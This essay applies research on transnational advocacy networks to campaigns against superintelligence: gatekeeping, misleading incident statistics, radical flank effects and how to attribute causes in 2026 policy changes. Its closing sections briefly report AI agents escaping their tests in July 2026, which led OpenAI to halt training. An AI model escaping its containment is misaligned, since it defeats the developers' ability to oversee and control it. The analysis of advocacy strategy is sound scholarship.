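Price (2003) reviewed seven books on cross-border activism, including Keck and Sikkink's, in *Transnational Civil Society and Advocacy in World Politics*. He thought they had established that activists matter even in military affairs, where governments are supposedly least open to them. He was most persuaded by Matthew Evangelista's study of the Soviet and Western scientists who campaigned for limits on missile defence, nuclear tests and conventional forces. Evangelista compared his explanation with others, such as economic trouble, the wishes of the Soviet military and American pressure. Price thought few other researchers had done this so carefully.

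The scientists' success is encouraging for campaigns about superintelligence, because what the scientists feared most, a nuclear war between the superpowers, had not happened either. They had a large advantage, though, because Hiroshima had shown everyone what the weapons could do.

Several of the books found that activists need leaders who worry about their country's reputation. Advocacy may therefore work best where it is least needed, a possibility Price takes from Sikkink. Google DeepMind, for example, answered PauseAI within a day, and a less scrupulous developer might not have answered at all. Evangelista's Soviet case counts against the idea. He found that outsiders rarely gain access to a centralised state but can have great influence once they do, whereas a fragmented state has many points of entry but struggles to carry anything out.

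The United States fits the second description, since campaigners have found sponsors for a ban in Congress but have little chance of passing it. China might fit the first, but this is a guess, because Price noted that researchers had largely neglected activism directed at China. Foreign campaigners in Beijing would also differ from the Soviet scientists, who worked for the state.

Later statistical work supports the premises about networks and targets. In a chapter of Evans and Rodríguez-Garavito's *Transnational Advocacy Networks*, Amanda Murdie and her colleagues summarise their research on public criticism of governments by more than a thousand international organisations. Such criticism was associated with less physical abuse by the state. It worked best where human rights groups were also active inside the country and where other governments, international bodies or celebrities joined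 in. But this research covers only physical abuse, so it cannot show what happens when the premise about harm does not hold.

The evidence is also biased towards successful campaigns. Price accepts that researchers can't say whether a weak treaty is better than none until they have studied norms that died. He also asks whether the victories of the 1990s depended on left-of-centre governments coming to power across the West at about the same time. He thinks studying the failures is mainly the critics' job. That may be fair among scholars, but campaigners deciding how to spend their money need to know how often campaigns like theirs fail.

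### Causes that nobody takes up

Some causes never get a major campaign. In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, Carpenter (2011) compared landmines and blinding lasers, which governments had restricted, with depleted uranium and autonomous weapons, which the main advocacy groups were then ignoring. She argues that the best-connected organisations in a network largely decide which issues the rest take up. It may be very hard to get attention for a cause they decline, however serious it is.

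Autonomous weapons show how quickly established groups can take up an issue they had ignored. Campaigners had been raising the issue since 2004, according to World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, but almost no established group listened. When Carpenter asked leading disarmament advocates about it in 2009, one answered, "You don't need a norm for science fiction." In spring 2011 no non-governmental organisation had the weapons formally on its agenda. The technology had not changed much when more influential people began talking about it. The president of the Red Cross raised the ethical problem in a speech in late 2011, and Human Rights Watch published its report in 2012.

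Carpenter's later book adds a case that Keck and Sikkink's conditions of vulnerable victims and a short causal chain do not explain. Opponents of infant male circumcision say it does bodily harm to people who cannot consent, and nobody disputes who does the cutting, but leading human rights organisations did not take up the issue.

Campaigners against superintelligence have partly avoided these gatekeepers by founding their own organisations, such as PauseAI and ControlAI, which did not have to wait for a disarmament group to agree that the danger was real. But a new organisation has to earn the trust that diplomats already give the Red Cross, and Carpenter's account suggests that one speech on superintelligence by the Red Cross's president might do more than another hundred signatures.

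### The information paradox

Campaigners' own reports may make them look ineffective. *The Information Paradox* (Sikkink, 2018) explains that the recorded number of abuses rises when activists teach people to notice an abuse and collect more reports of it. Activists also widen the definition, as feminists did when they won recognition of rape within marriage. A reader of the figures may conclude that the problem is growing and that activism has failed.

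Her main example is Brazil. Its average score for political terror, on a scale where 5 is the worst, rose from 3 in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly under military rule, to 4 under democracy from 1990 to 2013. Researchers derived the scores from reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department. The early reports dealt mainly with political prisoners, while the later ones were longer and included police killings of criminal suspects and murders by landowners' gunmen.

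The Brazilian case is a little weaker than it looks, because the scores begin in 1976 and miss the worst years of the dictatorship. Sikkink also admits that nobody knows whether the police kill more people now than they did then. But the political scientist Christopher Fariss has since used lists of events to correct such scores for changing standards. Countries that joined the UN convention against torture seemed to get worse under the uncorrected scores, but appear to improve under the corrected ones.

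Suppose AI developers have 1,000 serious incidents in a year and report 5% of them, or 50. A new law then cuts incidents to 600 and makes companies report 40% of them, or 240. Reports have nearly quintupled, although incidents have fallen by 40%.

Something like this has happened with sexual images of children. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received about 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Bloomberg found that the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had searched its AI training data with a filter set to flag doubtful cases. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found 3,440 AI-made abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. That increase was probably real, since more searching could hardly explain it and video generators had improved a great deal.

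Hospitals have the same problem. In a 1996 study, the organisational psychologist Amy Edmondson found that nursing units with better leadership recorded more drug errors, probably because nurses there felt safe admitting them.

A campaign can protect itself by publishing how it collects its figures and by tracking something that reporting cannot easily inflate, such as how long a company takes to notice an escape. More broadly, Sikkink suggests that activists produce fewer reports, use more leverage, and spend less effort raising standards than making powerful countries obey the existing ones. This advice suits campaigns on children's images better than campaigns on superintelligence, which have hardly any standard to enforce.

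### Drama and credibility

Striking stories attract attention, and careful figures tend to weaken them. In a 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic paid people five dollars and invited them to give some of it to a charity. People who read about one hungry girl in Mali gave $2.38 on average, and people who read statistics about hunger gave $1.14. People who read both gave $1.43, about 40% less than for the story alone.

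Networks that pair numbers with testimony may therefore make the testimony less persuasive. But officials, unlike donors filling in a survey, have advisers who check claims and may reject a story without figures.

Admitting uncertainty damages trust less than campaigners might fear. In five experiments published in 2020, one on the BBC News website, Anne Marthe van der Bles and her colleagues found that giving a numerical range lowered readers' trust only slightly. A vague verbal warning that the figure was uncertain lowered it more. A campaigner who cites METR's measurements could therefore state the 50% success rate without losing much trust. The conflict between vividness and accuracy is harder to resolve for a scenario such as *AI 2027*, because the detail that makes it vivid also makes it almost certain to be wrong somewhere.

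### Radical protest and access to officials

In sociology, the radical flank effect is the influence of a movement's radicals on its moderates. Herbert Haines, who named it, found that outside donations to moderate black organisations in the US rose in the 1960s as militants became more prominent.

Experiments and survey data suggest the same. In two studies published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg had a total of 2,772 Americans read about a movement with moderate and radical factions. Radical tactics, such as destroying property, made people more supportive of the moderates, but radical aims alone did not. A British survey of about 1,400 people, taken around Just Stop Oil's blockade of the M25 motorway in 2022, found that those who became more aware of the group also identified more with Friends of the Earth. But extreme protests usually reduce support for the groups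 that carry them out, as Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in 2020.

This evidence suggests that Stop AI's protests could help ControlAI, provided that people can tell the two groups apart. However, the experiments measured public opinion, and officials also have to consider security. In November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors after a threat that the company linked to someone previously associated with Stop AI, which says it is committed to non-violence. An incident like that could make officials less willing to meet any group with a similar name.

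Rebecca Johnson, whose study of the nuclear test ban Price discusses, describes a more useful division of labour, in which mass protest makes politicians insecure and they turn to moderate experts for a reasonable way out. She thinks direct action adds most when political conditions are unfavourable. This would suggest protest in Washington and briefings in London, though Price warns that nobody had compared enough successes with failures to confirm it.

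Campaigns that seek access to politicians can end up asking for less. Hall and colleagues report that organisations tend to moderate their demands as they become more professional. ControlAI may have moderated its own to gain access when it asked British parliamentarians to sign a statement that does not mention a ban.

### Pressure on companies and cooperation from them

Campaigns need AI companies to disclose their failures, and a boycott or a lawsuit can punish a company for disclosing them. Brayden King, who studied American boycotts between 1990 and 2005, found that companies gave in more often when the press covered the boycott heavily and when their reputations had already declined. By both measures, OpenAI would have been a promising target after July 2026, but much of the damage to its reputation came from its own disclosures.

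Aviation regulators faced the same problem and designed a reporting system to address it. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and publishes the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

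A government could offer AI companies a similar bargain, but campaigners cannot, because nobody can promise immunity from angry customers. Campaigners can, however, boycott a company that hid an incident or failed to fix it, rather than the one that disclosed most. Price cited Evangelista's work as evidence for engagement, because it found that private contacts with Soviet reformers achieved more than isolation would have. Others defend isolation, and Price concluded that researchers had not yet compared the two systematically.

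### Old promises and new ones

Campaigners who punish a government for breaking a commitment may make other governments reluctant to make one. Price describes a long-running debate about weak agreements. Defenders say they establish norms that grow stronger, as when Amnesty International used modest UN resolutions to win more specific rules. Critics say they encourage governments not to take international law seriously.

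George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. A high compliance rate may therefore mean that a commitment required little, which fits the G20's perfect compliance score on AI.

Campaigners can reduce the conflict by asking for small promises with exact terms. If a ministry promises to publish one threshold by a given month, it can easily do so, and everyone can see whether it has. When it keeps the promise, campaigners can say so and ask for the next step.

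Pressure can also drive a practice into secrecy. Amnesty's supporters adopted individual prisoners and wrote to governments about them. According to the political scientist Ann Marie Clark, whose book Price reviews, some governments responded by secretly killing opponents instead of imprisoning them, since the dead could not testify. An AI developer under pressure over its public releases could similarly keep its most dangerous models for internal use, where outsiders would know even less about them.

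### Incident or campaign?

Between July and November 2026, AI agents broke out of their tests, experts signed letters, legislators introduced a ban, and company leaders called for limits. These events came so close together that their order alone is very weak evidence that one caused another.

An incident and a campaign can also cause different parts of the same result. The US Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. The accident explains the timing, but much of the content came from people who had worked on it for years. For AI, this suggests asking separately why a measure passed when it did and why it took the form it did.

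Several kinds of evidence would help:

- **Earlier positions.** The House of Lords debated superintelligence in January 2026, six months before the break-in, so the incident cannot have caused those debates. A leader who had called for a slowdown before July needs less explaining than one who changed his mind afterwards.
- **Borrowed wording.** An official who copies an unusual phrase from a campaign has probably read it. But the computing threshold in Sanders and Casar's bill appears both in PauseAI's 2024 proposal and in the EU's AI Act, and the law is the likelier source.
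- **Inside accounts.** A leaked email or a candid interview would still be the best evidence of why an official acted. Public thanks are weaker, since politicians like to credit their supporters.
- **Comparison.** ControlAI could compare legislators it had briefed before July with others who had agreed to a meeting but not yet had one. If both groups spoke out equally afterwards, the incident was probably enough by itself.

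ControlAI could go further and choose at random whom to invite first. Daniel Bergan did something similar with a New Hampshire bill on workplace smoking, randomly choosing which state legislators would receive emails from supporters. Those who received them were more likely to vote for the bill.

By Keck and Sikkink's stages of influence, the campaigns' contribution seems clearest at the beginning:

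| Stage | What happened in 2026 | Likelier main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Debates in the House of Lords | Campaign |
| Stated positions | Leaders' call for control of frontier AI; company leaders' support for limits | Incidents, with the campaigns perhaps supplying some of the language |
| Procedures | Company promises of outside assessment | Incidents and fear of regulation |
| Policy | No ban on superintelligence | None |
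| Behaviour | OpenAI's halt to training; Anthropic's delay | Incidents |

The companies' own explanations support the last row, since OpenAI said it stopped because its agents had escaped. The campaigns may still have had an indirect effect. By the summer of 2026 campaigners had spent three years telling people that AI might escape human control, and without them more readers might have taken the break-in for an ordinary hack. A survey that had asked the same people about losing control of AI before and after July could test this by showing whether those who already knew of the campaigns reacted more strongly to the news.
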